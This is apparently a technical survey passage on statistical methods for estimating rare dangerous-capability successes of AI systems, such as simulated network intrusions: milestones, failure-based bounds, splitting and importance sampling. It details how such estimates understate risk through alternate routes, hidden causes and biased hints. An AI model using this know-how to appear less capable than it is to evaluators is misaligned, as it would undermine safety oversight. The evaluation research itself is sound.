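In Task B, the hard step should get about 46,000 times as many runs as each easy step. If a run at step i costs cᵢ, runs should be allocated in proportion to √(oᵢ/cᵢ), so a higher cost reduces a step's share of the runs.

For a relative error r, the best allocation of runs among k steps needs (Σ√oᵢ)²/r² runs, and an equal split needs kΣoᵢ/r². The best allocation can't reduce the number of runs by more than a factor of k. In Task B it reduces the number by a factor of almost exactly ten, from 2.1 × 10¹² to 2.1 × 10¹¹, which is still far too many.

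To use the rule, evaluators also need rough values of the probabilities it is meant to help them measure. A small pilot test can supply these for ordinary steps. At a severe bottleneck, the pilot will contain only failures, so evaluators will learn where to put the remaining runs but not how many they will need.

### Ten tasks graded in two ways

The variance formula covers only random error. To check whether milestone estimates are also biased, Højmark and colleagues used the ten tasks on which they had tested expert best-of-N. Each task had between two and eight milestones. They ran the agent 100 times from the start and 100 times from each milestone. The starting states for the milestone runs were copied from successful runs of the previous milestone, so the agent continued from its own work.

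The agent had to submit intermediate answers, so the researchers could grade each full run in two ways. Idealized grading counted a run as a success only if every intermediate answer was correct and in the right order, while outcome-based grading considered only the final answer. Six of the ten tasks are shown here, with the upper end of each estimate's 97.5% interval.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Every milestone correct | Final answer correct |
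|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow puzzles through a set of folders | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Work out who gave no Secret Santa gift | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Edit a script, run it and edit it again | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

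With idealized grading, the intervals contained the measured success rate for nine of the ten tasks. When only the outcome counted, seven of the ten intervals missed it, and all ten estimates were too low. Two of the seven misses were by less than two percentage points, which could be chance with 100 runs. The intervals for the folder and freon tasks missed by more than 25 points, which is too much to be chance.

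Under idealized grading, the estimate missed only on the script-editing task. The measured rate of 1% there comes from a single success in 100 runs, so the true rate could easily be lower. The prepared states were also a problem, because only seven runs passed the first milestone, all with poor work, and every run at the second milestone started from one of those seven. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, well above the measured rate. The variance formula doesn't include error from the choice of starting points, because it treats them as given.

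### Other routes around a bottleneck

Højmark and colleagues attribute the low estimates to successful runs that didn't follow the milestones. The milestone method doesn't count these runs. In the folder task, 46% of runs passed every milestone in order, and another 33% reached the correct final answer in some other way.

Let M be the chance of succeeding through the milestones and R the chance of succeeding by any other route. Then P = M + R, and even a perfect estimate of M is too low by a factor of

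P/M = 1 + R/M.

In the folder task this factor was about 1.7. With a severe bottleneck it can be much larger, because M is tiny and even an unlikely detour can be far more probable. In the simulated attack on an online retailer, the fourth stage is to exploit a known flaw and run code on the web server. Suppose a system has a one in a billion chance of doing that, but in one run out of 10,000 it finds a forgotten backup file that contains the cloud credentials. The milestone estimate is then at most one in a billion, because it covers only the prescribed route, while P is about one in 10,000, because the backup file lets the system complete the task without the fourth stage.

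Flexible ordering has a similar effect. Suppose a program has three bugs and the system always fixes all of them, in a random order. If the milestones require a particular order, the system passes the first with probability 1/3, the second with probability 1/2 and the third with certainty. The product is 1/6, even though P is 1. Højmark and colleagues mention crosswords and debugging large codebases as examples, and expect the problem to get worse as tasks become more complex.

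Evaluators can reduce the error by defining milestones by what the system has achieved, not how it got there. "Holds the cloud credentials" includes a system that got them from the backup file, while "has exploited the flaw" doesn't. But broader milestones usually mean fewer and larger steps, so multiplying the success rates of the steps reduces the number of runs needed by less. Evaluators can also let each run continue to the end and count any success. A hundred runs will probably miss a route that works once in 10,000, though, so evaluators need knowledge of the task to claim that no other route exists. That claim is easier to defend for a file behind strong encryption than for a network with hundreds of programs on it.

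This bias is dangerous when a developer wants to show that a system is incapable, because a low milestone estimate may mean that the task is hard or only that the evaluators' chosen method is hard.

### Clean starts and real ones

Multiplying the steps' success rates can also fail because steps go differently in a full run than they do from a prepared state. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on subtasks that involve retrieving and changing data through web services, both alone and in chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks. For chains of two, the product of the separate success rates almost exactly matched the models' actual success rate. For chains of 20, the product was 41.4%, but the models succeeded 74.4% of the time. The product therefore overstated the difficulty threefold, at 1.27 bits instead of 0.43.

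Wan and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the chains were graded only on the final result and the earlier steps it depended on, so a model could skip some of the others. Second, a model that did well on the early part of a chain tended to do well on the rest, so failures didn't compound as independent failures would. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

The failures were also concentrated in two of the nine simulated environments that the 74.4% average covers. In those two, models failed 169 of 190 chains, and in 167 of those failures they had done the work correctly but submitted a wrong or incomplete final answer. In the other seven environments, they succeeded about 92% of the time. So most of the difficulty of the long chains came from submitting the final answer in two environments, which an average loss per subtask would hide.

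Prepared states can also make a step look too easy, because a state written by a human contains none of the model's own earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studied long, repetitive tasks and found that models make more mistakes when their context includes their earlier ones. Limiting a model's context to its most recent turns improved its performance considerably. The effect of earlier mistakes may matter less for current systems, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that it disappears when models reason at length before answering.

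These errors have typically been a factor of two or three in these experiments. An error that large is serious for a task with a success rate near 50%, but small compared with the difference between success rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹² at a bottleneck.

### When every run fails

At a severe bottleneck, every recorded attempt usually fails. The estimated probability of passing the step is then zero, and so is the estimate of P. Evaluators can still calculate an upper limit.

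The 3/n rule for 95% confidence comes from setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solving for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Doctors use the same rule for complications that haven't happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can't rule out a death rate of 3%.

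At 97.5% confidence the limit is about 3.7/n. For ten runs the approximation is poor, and the exact formula gives 0.31.

Now suppose a task has four milestones and the system fails all ten runs at each. Multiplying four limits of 0.31 would give about 0.009, but this is needlessly high. If all four probabilities really were 0.31, the chance of forty failures would be 0.025⁴, or about four in ten million. It is enough to require that the whole record have a chance of at least 2.5%:

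[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]¹⁰ ≥ 0.025.

Under this condition, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when the four probabilities are equal. Each is then 0.088, so P is at most 0.088⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

If the system instead passes the first three milestones in every run and fails the fourth ten times, the first three probabilities could all be 1. The limit on P is then the limit for the fourth step alone, about 0.31, which is roughly 5,000 times higher than 6 × 10⁻⁵ with the same forty runs. The evaluators would need about 61,000 failures at the fourth milestone to bring the limit down to 6 × 10⁻⁵.

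The limits differ so much because four small probabilities multiply to a much smaller one, while a task with a bottleneck has only one small probability. The next table shows how many failures would support a limit of one in a billion at 97.5% confidence. The failures are split equally among the milestones that the system never passes, and it always passes the others.

| Milestones that the system never passes | Failures needed in total |
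|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 billion |
| 2 | 117,000 |
| 3 | 3,700 |
| 4 | 660 |
| 6 | 120 |

A few hundred runs can thus support a very strong claim about a system that fails at every step, but not about one that fails at a single step. The second system may be no more likely to succeed, since its true P could be 10⁻³⁰ and the upper limit after ten failures would still be 0.31.

Failures from the normal starting point support even fewer conclusions, because they cover only the steps the system reached. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's early failures in AISI's simulated industrial attack gave no evidence about its ability to attack the industrial equipment, because it got stuck before reaching that equipment. Runs started from prepared states could have tested those later steps.

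### What a failed attempt erases

A limit on P covers one attempt at the whole task, but an attacker may keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out what an all-failure record, or "clean sheet", implies about a long campaign. They count each try at a single milestone as one attempt. They compare the extremes of full reset, where any failure sends the system back to the beginning, and full retention, where it keeps every milestone it has passed.

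Suppose there are k milestones, each with a small probability p of success per attempt, and the system makes B attempts. Under full reset, it needs k successes in a row. Such a run can end at any of B − k + 1 attempts, and the probability of a run ending at a given one is pᵏ, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − k + 1)pᵏ. Under full retention, the successes can fall on any k of the B attempts. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose them, so the chance of finishing is roughly (Bp)ᵏ/k! while Bp is small. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts therefore roughly doubles the chance of finishing under full reset but multiplies it by about 16 under full retention.

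Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a record published by Google DeepMind. On a task to implement a research paper, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra had each failed all ten runs at all four milestones. The researchers asked how many attempts a system with this record could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

Under full reset, the simple formula allows 169 attempts, since 166 × 6 × 10⁻⁵ is just under 1%. This limit is slightly too low because the formula ignores the attempts that partly successful tries use up. A computer-assisted proof raised the limit to 185, and 186 would be too many. Under full retention, the same forty failures cover only 10 attempts.

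The benefit of extra testing also differs greatly between the two rules. These figures are for four milestones and the same 1% target, using the simple formula for full reset.

| Failures at each milestone | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of failures roughly halves the limit on each step's probability. Under full reset, the risk depends on the product of all four step probabilities, so the risk falls about sixteenfold and the system can make about 15 times as many attempts. Under full retention, it can make only about twice as many.

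The reset rule matters much less when one step is the bottleneck. Suppose the first three milestones are certain and only the fourth is hard. Each failure at the fourth uses four attempts under full reset, because the system has to redo the other three, and one attempt under full retention. A long campaign therefore gets about four times as many tries at the hard step when it keeps its progress, and the risk is about four times as high. But under either rule, ten failures are too few to show that the risk in even one complete trial is at most 1%, since the upper limit on the chance of passing the hard step is still 0.31. Showing that would take 368 failures.

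### Sharing tests among the milestones that matter

Many real tasks have checkpoints that save progress at some milestones but not others. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues divide such a task into segments, where a failure erases only the progress in the current segment. They call a segment active if the system would rarely complete it within the whole campaign, and free if the system would almost certainly complete it.

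Suppose a task has four milestones, each with a 1% chance of success, and a checkpoint after the third. The first segment needs three successes in a row, which takes about a million attempts on average, while the second needs one success, which takes about a hundred. In a campaign of 10,000 attempts, the first segment is therefore the bottleneck. A system that got through it would usually have plenty of attempts left for the second, so the fourth milestone hardly lowers the overall risk.

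They proved that, when the acceptable risk is very small, the most efficient test divides its runs equally among the milestones in active segments and gives almost none to the rest. In the example, each of the first three milestones gets a third of the runs. The √((1 − p)/p) rule gives a different split because it minimises the error of an estimate when the odds are roughly known. The equal split minimises the number of failures needed to set a limit when the evaluators expect no successes anywhere and have no reason to favour one active milestone over another.

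An evaluator who knows that three milestones are easy should put all the runs at the fourth, and both rules then give the same allocation. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues extended their result to tasks where some step probabilities are known in advance. Under full reset, with m uncertain milestones, the number of failures needed grows as B^(1/m), where B is the length of the campaign. A campaign 10,000 times as long therefore requires ten times as many failures if four milestones are uncertain, and 10,000 times as many if only one is.

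### Failures with a common cause

The limits can be multiplied only if the chance of passing each milestone stays below its limit whatever has already happened in the campaign. A low average chance isn't enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose two steps depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product is 1/4. But if both steps need heads, the agent succeeds half the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds.

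Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a similar counterexample for long campaigns. Suppose one user in a hundred gives the system software tools that make every step easy, and the system always fails without them. An evaluator who tests two milestones separately, with a new random user for each run, will measure a 1% success rate at each. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one in 10,000 for passing both. But a user with the tools passes both milestones on the first try, so the true chance of success is 1%.

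The same thing can happen with the four-milestone record. If a single hidden cause decides whether a run succeeds, and it varies independently from run to run, forty failures only show that the cause is present less than 8.8% of the time, so P could be as high as 8.8% instead of 6 × 10⁻⁵. The forty short runs are then no stronger evidence than forty failed runs of the whole task. If the cause stays the same throughout the test, for example because the evaluators left the tools out of every run, the failures are no evidence of how the system would do with those tools.

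A hidden cause of this kind is itself a bottleneck. The second milestone's step probability counts only runs that passed the first, and all of those have the tools. The first step therefore has a probability of 1% and the second is certain, even though they look equally hard when tested separately. Evaluators could discover this by starting the second milestone from a copy of a successful run, provided the copy included the tools. If every run has failed at the first milestone, they have no successful run to copy.

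## Estimating the bottleneck by splitting it into smaller stages

The milestone method reduces the compute needed to reach a hard step, but not to pass it. If the AI has a 10⁻¹² chance of passing the step, evaluators still need about 10¹⁴ runs to estimate that chance to within 10%, even when every run starts just before the step. But if they could divide the step into twelve stages, each with a 1/10 chance of success, about 130,000 short runs would be enough.

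Splitting methods divide a rare event in this way. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces them to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951, who wanted to know how many particles get through a shield. Very few simulated particles got through, so whenever one got deeper into the shield, they replaced it with several copies, each counting for a share of the original. Au and Beck introduced a version called subset simulation in 2001 to estimate how often engineered structures fail. Cérou and Guyader published adaptive multilevel splitting in 2007, and *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats the two as the same method.

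### Keeping the attempts that get furthest

Splitting needs a score that measures how far an attempt has come. The basic procedure is then:

1. Start N attempts and score each one.
2. Choose a level, keep the attempts that reach it, and record what fraction they make up.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N attempts again, and let each copy continue with fresh randomness.
4. Repeat with higher levels until the level is success itself.
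5. Multiply the recorded fractions.

Evaluators copy a language model's partial attempt by saving the text so far and having the model continue it several times. For an agent, they must also copy the state of the computers it is working on.

If half the attempts pass at each of 40 stages, the estimate is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The relative variance follows the same formula as for milestones, Σ(1 − pᵢ)/(Npᵢ), as long as the attempts at each stage are effectively independent. The table shows what it takes to measure a probability of 10⁻¹² to within 10%.

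| Equal stages | Chance of passing each | Attempts per stage | Stage runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 200 million | 400 million |
| 4 | 1/1,000 | 400,000 | 1.6 million |
| 12 | 1/10 | 10,800 | 130,000 |
| 17 | about 1/5 | 6,900 | 118,000 |
| 40 | about 1/2 | 4,000 | 159,000 |

Splitting the bottleneck into more stages always reduces the number of attempts needed at each stage, but the total is lowest when about a fifth of the attempts survive each stage. As the stages get finer, the relative variance of the estimate approaches −ln(P)/N, where P is the chance of passing the whole bottleneck and N is the number of attempts per stage. If P is one in a trillion, that is only 27.6/N.

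The stages should also be about equally hard, for the same reason that the milestone method saves the most runs when the difficulty is spread evenly. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, found that the estimate's variance is lowest when all the stage probabilities are equal.

In the adaptive version, evaluators choose each level as they go rather than in advance, for example by setting it at the median score of the current attempts so that half survive. The 2026 paper *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* uses adaptive levels for language models, with intermediate events of increasing severity.

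Attempts that reach the same level may still differ in their chance of success. Lagnoux and Lezaud (2016), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, separate the variance of the estimate into one part due to these differences and another due to the number of levels. The best levels remove the first part, so an attempt's chance of success no longer depends on how it reached its level.

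### Giving each attempt a weight

The basic procedure discards every attempt that falls short of a level, even if it might have recovered. The weighted ensemble method keeps some of these attempts and tracks how much each one counts. Huber and Kim developed it in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

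They start N empty responses with a weight of 1/N each and have the model extend all of them by a few tokens. They then group responses that seem about equally likely to end up showing the behaviour they are looking for, and give each group about the same number of places in the next round. They fill a group's places by drawing from its responses at random, in proportion to weight, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies. They repeat this until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those that show the behaviour.

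Suppose 1,000 responses each have a weight of 0.001 and ten of them look promising. If the promising ones and the rest get 500 places each, each promising copy has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002, and each other copy has a weight of 0.99/500, or 0.00198. Half the effort now goes to a group with 1% of the probability, and the weights correct for this.

The estimate is unbiased however the evaluators form the groups. If a response has weight w in a group with total weight W and n places, it fills nw/W places on average. Each copy has a weight of W/n, so the copies' total weight still averages w. The model also writes every extension as it normally would, so no step changes the average. The estimate is therefore right on average even with a useless score, but individual estimates may vary too much to be usable.

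### What a jump does to the variance

Let ψ be the chance that a partial attempt succeeds if the system carries on. At the start of a bottleneck step, ψ equals the step probability p, and at the end it is either 0 or 1. Splitting finds attempts whose ψ has risen and copies them. In the twelve-stage example, ψ rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹, then to 10⁻¹⁰ and so on, and splitting can copy attempts after each tenfold rise.

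Suppose success depends on a single move, which the system gets right once in a trillion attempts. Before that move, ψ is 10⁻¹² for every attempt, including the one that is about to succeed. Copying some attempts and dropping others makes no difference, because they all have the same chance of success.

The variance formula that Liu and colleagues derived for weighted ensemble makes this precise:

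variance = Σ E[Σ wᵢ²Uᵢ] + Σ E[Σ (W_b²/n_b)V_b].

The outer sums run over the checkpoints, and E is the average over repetitions of the whole procedure. Uᵢ is the variance in ψ that arises as attempt i continues to the next checkpoint, and wᵢ is that attempt's weight. V_b is the variance in ψ among the attempts in group b, which has total weight W_b and n_b places.

Before the decisive move ψ is constant, so every U and every V is zero. At the move, ψ becomes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives each attempt a U of p(1 − p). The weights add up to one, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/N. The variance is therefore at least

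p(1 − p)/N,

which is exactly the variance of N plain attempts at the step. Relative to p², it is about 1/(Np). With 10,000 copies and twelve equal stages, the relative error would be about 10%. With 10,000 copies and a single jump, someone would have to repeat the whole procedure about 100 million times to see one success.

Splitting can do worse than plain sampling here. If copying leaves some attempts with much larger weights than others, the sum of the squared weights is above 1/N, so the variance is higher than with plain sampling.

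Real attempts will differ somewhat before the decisive move, and splitting can exploit the differences. But if m is the highest ψ that any attempt reaches before that move, N copies produce at most Nm successes on average. If good preparation raises the system's chance from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹, for example, splitting could save a factor of up to 1,000, but it would still take about a billion copies to see one success. In Task B, which has nine steps with a success probability of 1/2 and one with 2⁻³¹, splitting saves a factor of 512, the same as the milestone method.

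### Why the ideal score is out of reach

Even when ψ rises gradually, evaluators need a score that rises with it. The ideal score is ψ itself, but Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that using it is circular, because ψ at the start of an attempt is the probability the evaluators want to know.

Calculating ψ directly would mean adding up the probabilities of all successful continuations. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of only ten tokens.

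The alternative is to train a second model to predict ψ from recorded attempts. It would need examples of success, which occur on average once in every 1/p attempts. For a step with p = 10⁻¹², that is a trillion attempts per example. Collecting a hundred examples would already be enough to estimate p directly, by dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts.

A clear definition of success doesn't provide a score either. Yang and colleagues use the example of an agent that deletes important data through a combination of tool calls. It is easy to check afterwards whether the data is gone, but the result is "no" both for an agent that was one command away from deleting it and for one that never considered doing so.

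Liu and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that a score only has to separate attempts with different prospects, not equal ψ. A crude score that puts most of the better attempts in one group can still save a lot of work. This answers the circularity argument for tasks where ψ rises gradually and someone can recognise the signs of progress. It doesn't help when ψ jumps, because there are no earlier differences between attempts to measure.

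When a splitting run ends without a success, evaluators can't tell from the result whether ψ was flat or the score was bad. The failures are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures would be. If 10,000 copies all descend from one attempt that scanned the wrong server, they may all fail for that reason, so the 3/N rule doesn't apply.

### Smaller stages inside the hard step

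Evaluators may be able to divide a step that the system cannot. For example, a blind guess opens the silent eight-digit lock with probability 10⁻⁸. Because the evaluators know the code, they can keep the attempts with the correct first digit, copy them, and repeat this for each later digit. Each correct digit raises ψ tenfold. With eight stages, each passed with probability 1/10, estimating the chance of opening the lock to a relative error of 10% takes 7,200 copies per stage, or 57,600 digits in total. Plain sampling would take ten billion complete guesses to reach the same error.

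Evaluators who have a working exploit could do something similar with a network intrusion, for example by scoring whether the system has opened the vulnerable program and what kind of input it has tried. With a weighted ensemble, they could still count any real success, including one by a route they hadn't foreseen, but most of the copies would be on the expected route. If an unforeseen route accounts for most of P, nearly every estimate will be too low and an occasional one will be far too high.

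Finer stages help only if the system makes the choice in parts. For a language model the smallest part is one token, and there evaluators can avoid the jump by reading the token's probability instead of waiting for the model to produce it. Yang and colleagues did this to get reference values for rare events in which a given token appears somewhere in a text. At each position where the token hasn't appeared yet, they took the model's probability of writing it next, and added these up along the text:

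estimate from one text = Σ Pr(token comes next | text so far).

The average over many texts is exactly the chance that the token appears at least once. Every text contributes to this average, even if the token never appears in it. For the rarest events reported in 50-token texts by GPT-2 Small, the reference values had a relative error of 0.74%. With plain sampling, estimating an event with probability 10⁻⁹ to within a relative error of 10% takes about 10¹¹ texts.

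This removes the decisive move's U from the variance formula, because the evaluators calculate that move's probability instead of estimating it from samples. They need access to the model's token probabilities, and a single token must determine success. Yang and colleagues found the calculation harder for events that need several tokens, because the last token can complete the event only if the earlier ones are already in the text. An exploit usually takes many tokens and can be worded in many ways.

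### Signals from inside the model

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may show where an attempt is heading before the text does. Liu and colleagues tested this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. From about a million plain samples, they estimated a 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ chance that a harmless opening about a girl and an old cabinet would lead to a story that an automatic classifier rates as highly toxic.

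They compared several ways of grouping the partial stories. Some used only the classifier's toxicity score. Others first grouped stories with similar activations, then switched to the toxicity score. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. The gain is the number of plain samples that would be as informative as one sample from the method.

| Grouping | Average estimate | Estimates of zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
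| Random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Layer 3 activations for the latest token, then toxicity | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Layer 4 activations averaged over all tokens, then toxicity | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Splitting on the toxicity score alone worked worse than not splitting. An early fragment of a story usually contains nothing toxic, so the score can't distinguish fragments that will become toxic from those that won't. The activations could distinguish them to some extent, but the best gain was only about twofold.

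The share of zeros overstates how well the method works. With 14,336 plain samples, about 84% of estimates would be zero, compared with 2.9% for the best grouping. But that grouping's estimates had a standard deviation of 1.6 times the true value. About three-quarters of its final stories were toxic, but many of them probably descended from the same few fragments and so weren't independent successes. The reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ is also rough, because it is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million samples.

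Liu and colleagues estimated how often particular harmful requests succeed on Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from Meta. The version with activations came closer to the reference values than the version with the harmfulness score alone. Its estimate was 2.23% on average for a disinformation request with a reference rate of 2.59%, and 0.31% for a request about illegal goods with a reference rate of 0.25%.

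These events are common enough to measure by plain sampling. With the same 1,024 samples, plain estimates of the disinformation rate would have a standard deviation of 0.50 percentage points, compared with 0.52 for the weighted ensemble. For illegal goods, the standard deviation would be 0.16 points with plain sampling and was 0.07 with the ensemble. Both comparisons rest on only five repetitions. The results fit the theory that splitting helps more as events become rarer, but they don't test it on events anywhere near as rare as one in a billion.

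This method lets evaluators change what counts as success after the runs are finished. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting the samples, which made the event more than six times as common. When they recounted the same weighted samples, the estimates from the versions that used activations were within about 2% of the new reference value. An evaluator who discovers an overlooked route to success could recount old runs in the same way, if some of those runs took it.

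Using activations requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. It also requires that some attempts already have better prospects than others. Activations may show that the model has settled on a promising plan it hasn't written down, but they can't predict the decisive move if it is a random guess the model hasn't made yet.

### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) goes further and applies splitting to the activations themselves. It uses Wu and Hilton's test setting, in which the input is random and the model always outputs its top-scoring token. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs a particular token.

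The output shows only whether the target token won, so it can't measure partial progress. But the model first computes a raw score for every token, and the margin between the target's score and the best competitor's score is continuous. An input is closer to producing the target when the target loses by a smaller margin. Parulekar and Liu use this margin to set their levels, and the event occurs when it reaches zero.

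Text is hard to adjust in small steps, so the method uses the activations just before the model computes its token scores. It collects these activations for many real inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and draws a population of artificial activations from that distribution. It keeps those with the largest margins, copies them, and moves each copy slightly at random. It rejects moves that take the margin below the current level or that are too unlikely under the fitted distribution. The rejection rule is probabilistic so that the copies follow the correct distribution. The estimate is the product of the surviving fractions, as usual.

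They tested the method on models with one, two and four layers, using eight types of input and choosing target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that search for suitable input texts often found none and gave an estimate of zero. The strongest alternative was Wu and Hilton's activation method, which recombines parts of observed activations as if the parts were independent. It tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

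Splitting was less biased than the competing method, and it had the lower error for all three models when Parulekar and Liu compared the logarithms of the estimated and true probabilities. But its errors varied more from token to token. The competing method did better on measures that penalise underestimates heavily, because most of its errors were overestimates.

Some of the estimates were far too low, most visibly for the "hex" inputs. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to the fitted distribution, which treats the coordinates of the activations as independent after a rescaling and has tails that don't always match those of real activations. A rare event lies far out in the tails, where there is little data to fit, so a small mismatch can change the estimate by orders of magnitude. Parulekar and Liu chose a heavy-tailed distribution, the Student-t, partly because the typical loss in tuning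 was about five times as high with a bell curve.

Running more copies in activation space makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias, because the copies come from an approximation. Weighted ensemble estimates don't have this problem, since the model writes every continuation. A poor score makes them vary more but leaves their average correct. The activation-space method can also pass through activations that no input text would produce. This lets it find a smooth path to an event that real inputs reach only abruptly, but some of the probability it measures may belong to those unreachable activations.

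Such estimates are hard to check when the event is very rare. The reference values come from 2³² random inputs, so an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times, which gives a relative error of nearly 50%. The tests also cover only a single output token from small models with random inputs. An agent's attempt at a network intrusion involves thousands of tokens and the responses of other computers, and nobody has a margin that measures how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

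## Estimating the bottleneck by importance sampling

Splitting can't get past a sudden jump because it only copies what the system does by itself. Importance sampling changes the chance of the jump. Evaluators make the decisive move common, for example by giving a hint, and then correct each sample for how much more likely they made it.

### The identity

Let y be the text that a system writes in one attempt, and let p(y) be the probability that it writes exactly that text without help. Let q(y) be the probability of the same text under a changed distribution, called the proposal distribution. The unaided success probability P is the sum of p(y) over all the texts that succeed. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

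P = Σ p(y) × 1(success) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × 1(success) = E_q[(p/q) × 1(success)].

Here 1(success) is 1 for a text that succeeds and 0 for one that fails, and E_q is the average over texts drawn from q. So evaluators can draw N texts from q, give each success a weight of p(y)/q(y), count each failure as zero, and average the results. If they start every attempt just before the bottleneck step, the same formula gives the probability of completing that step.

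The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal gives some probability to every text that could succeed unaided. How much it varies depends on the weights.

### A hint as a measuring tool

To use a hint this way, evaluators would measure a bottleneck step as follows:

1. Start the system just before the step, with the hint in its instructions.
2. Let it attempt the step, and multiply the probabilities of the tokens it writes to get q(y).
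3. Check automatically whether the attempt passed.
4. Remove the hint, run the same text through the model again, and multiply the token probabilities to get p(y).
5. Average p(y)/q(y) over all the attempts, counting failures as zero.

The fourth step takes one pass through the model however small p(y) is, as does computing the likelihood of a hint's text. But here the system generates its own wording, so the average also includes wordings that the evaluators didn't think of.

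If the hint for the silent lock contains its eight-digit code, the system will type the code almost every time, so q(y) is close to 1. If the system can only guess blindly without the hint, p(y) is 10⁻⁸. We can then measure p(y) with a single hinted attempt, whereas plain sampling would need ten billion guesses to estimate it to within 10%.

When an agent attacks a network, the record of an attempt also contains other computers' responses. A server responds to a given command in the same way whether or not the agent had a hint, so the probabilities of these responses cancel, and only the tokens the agent writes affect the weight.

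### Three wordings

Now suppose that three different commands would pass the step.

| Command | Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.3 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Second | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.3 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Third | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The true step probability is the sum of the second column, 10⁻⁸. With the hint, the system passes 61% of the time.

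Twenty hinted attempts will typically contain about six of the first command, six of the second and eight failures. Adding up the weights and dividing by twenty gives 5 × 10⁻⁹, half the true value. The third command comes up in only 1% of hinted attempts, so the chance that all twenty miss it is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If it does come up once, it adds 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the estimate is about three times the true value. The high and low estimates average out to the right answer, but most evaluators would get a number that is too low.

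An evaluator who saw only the first two commands would find no sign of a problem in the results. They would calculate a standard error of about 25% and report roughly 5 × 10⁻⁹, give or take 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, but the true value is almost four standard errors higher. Another common check is the effective sample size, which falls when a few large weights dominate the average. For the successes in this sample, it would be about 74% of their actual number, which would not suggest a problem. If the sample included the third command in its proper proportion, the figure would be 6%.

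More attempts solve the problem in this example. About 300 give a 95% chance of seeing the third command, and about 2,500 reduce the relative error to 10%. Plain sampling would still need four million times as many.

### Why an even boost matters more than a high success rate

Yang and colleagues separate the variance of the estimate into two parts:

relative variance = [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r] / N.

Here r is the proposal's success rate, and the chi-square divergence, χ², measures how unevenly the proposal boosts the probabilities of the different ways of succeeding. It is zero if the proposal multiplies them all by the same factor. In the example, the first part of the variance is 0.6 and the second is 23.9, so nearly all the variance comes from the uneven boost.

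A vaguer hint could therefore be a better measuring tool. If it got the system past the step only 30% of the time but boosted all three commands equally, 233 attempts would give a 10% error. A hint that spells out one exact command tends to boost them unequally, because the system will copy that command and neglect the others. When evaluators only want to get a system past a step, though, a hint with a higher success rate is better.

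### When the hint hides a route

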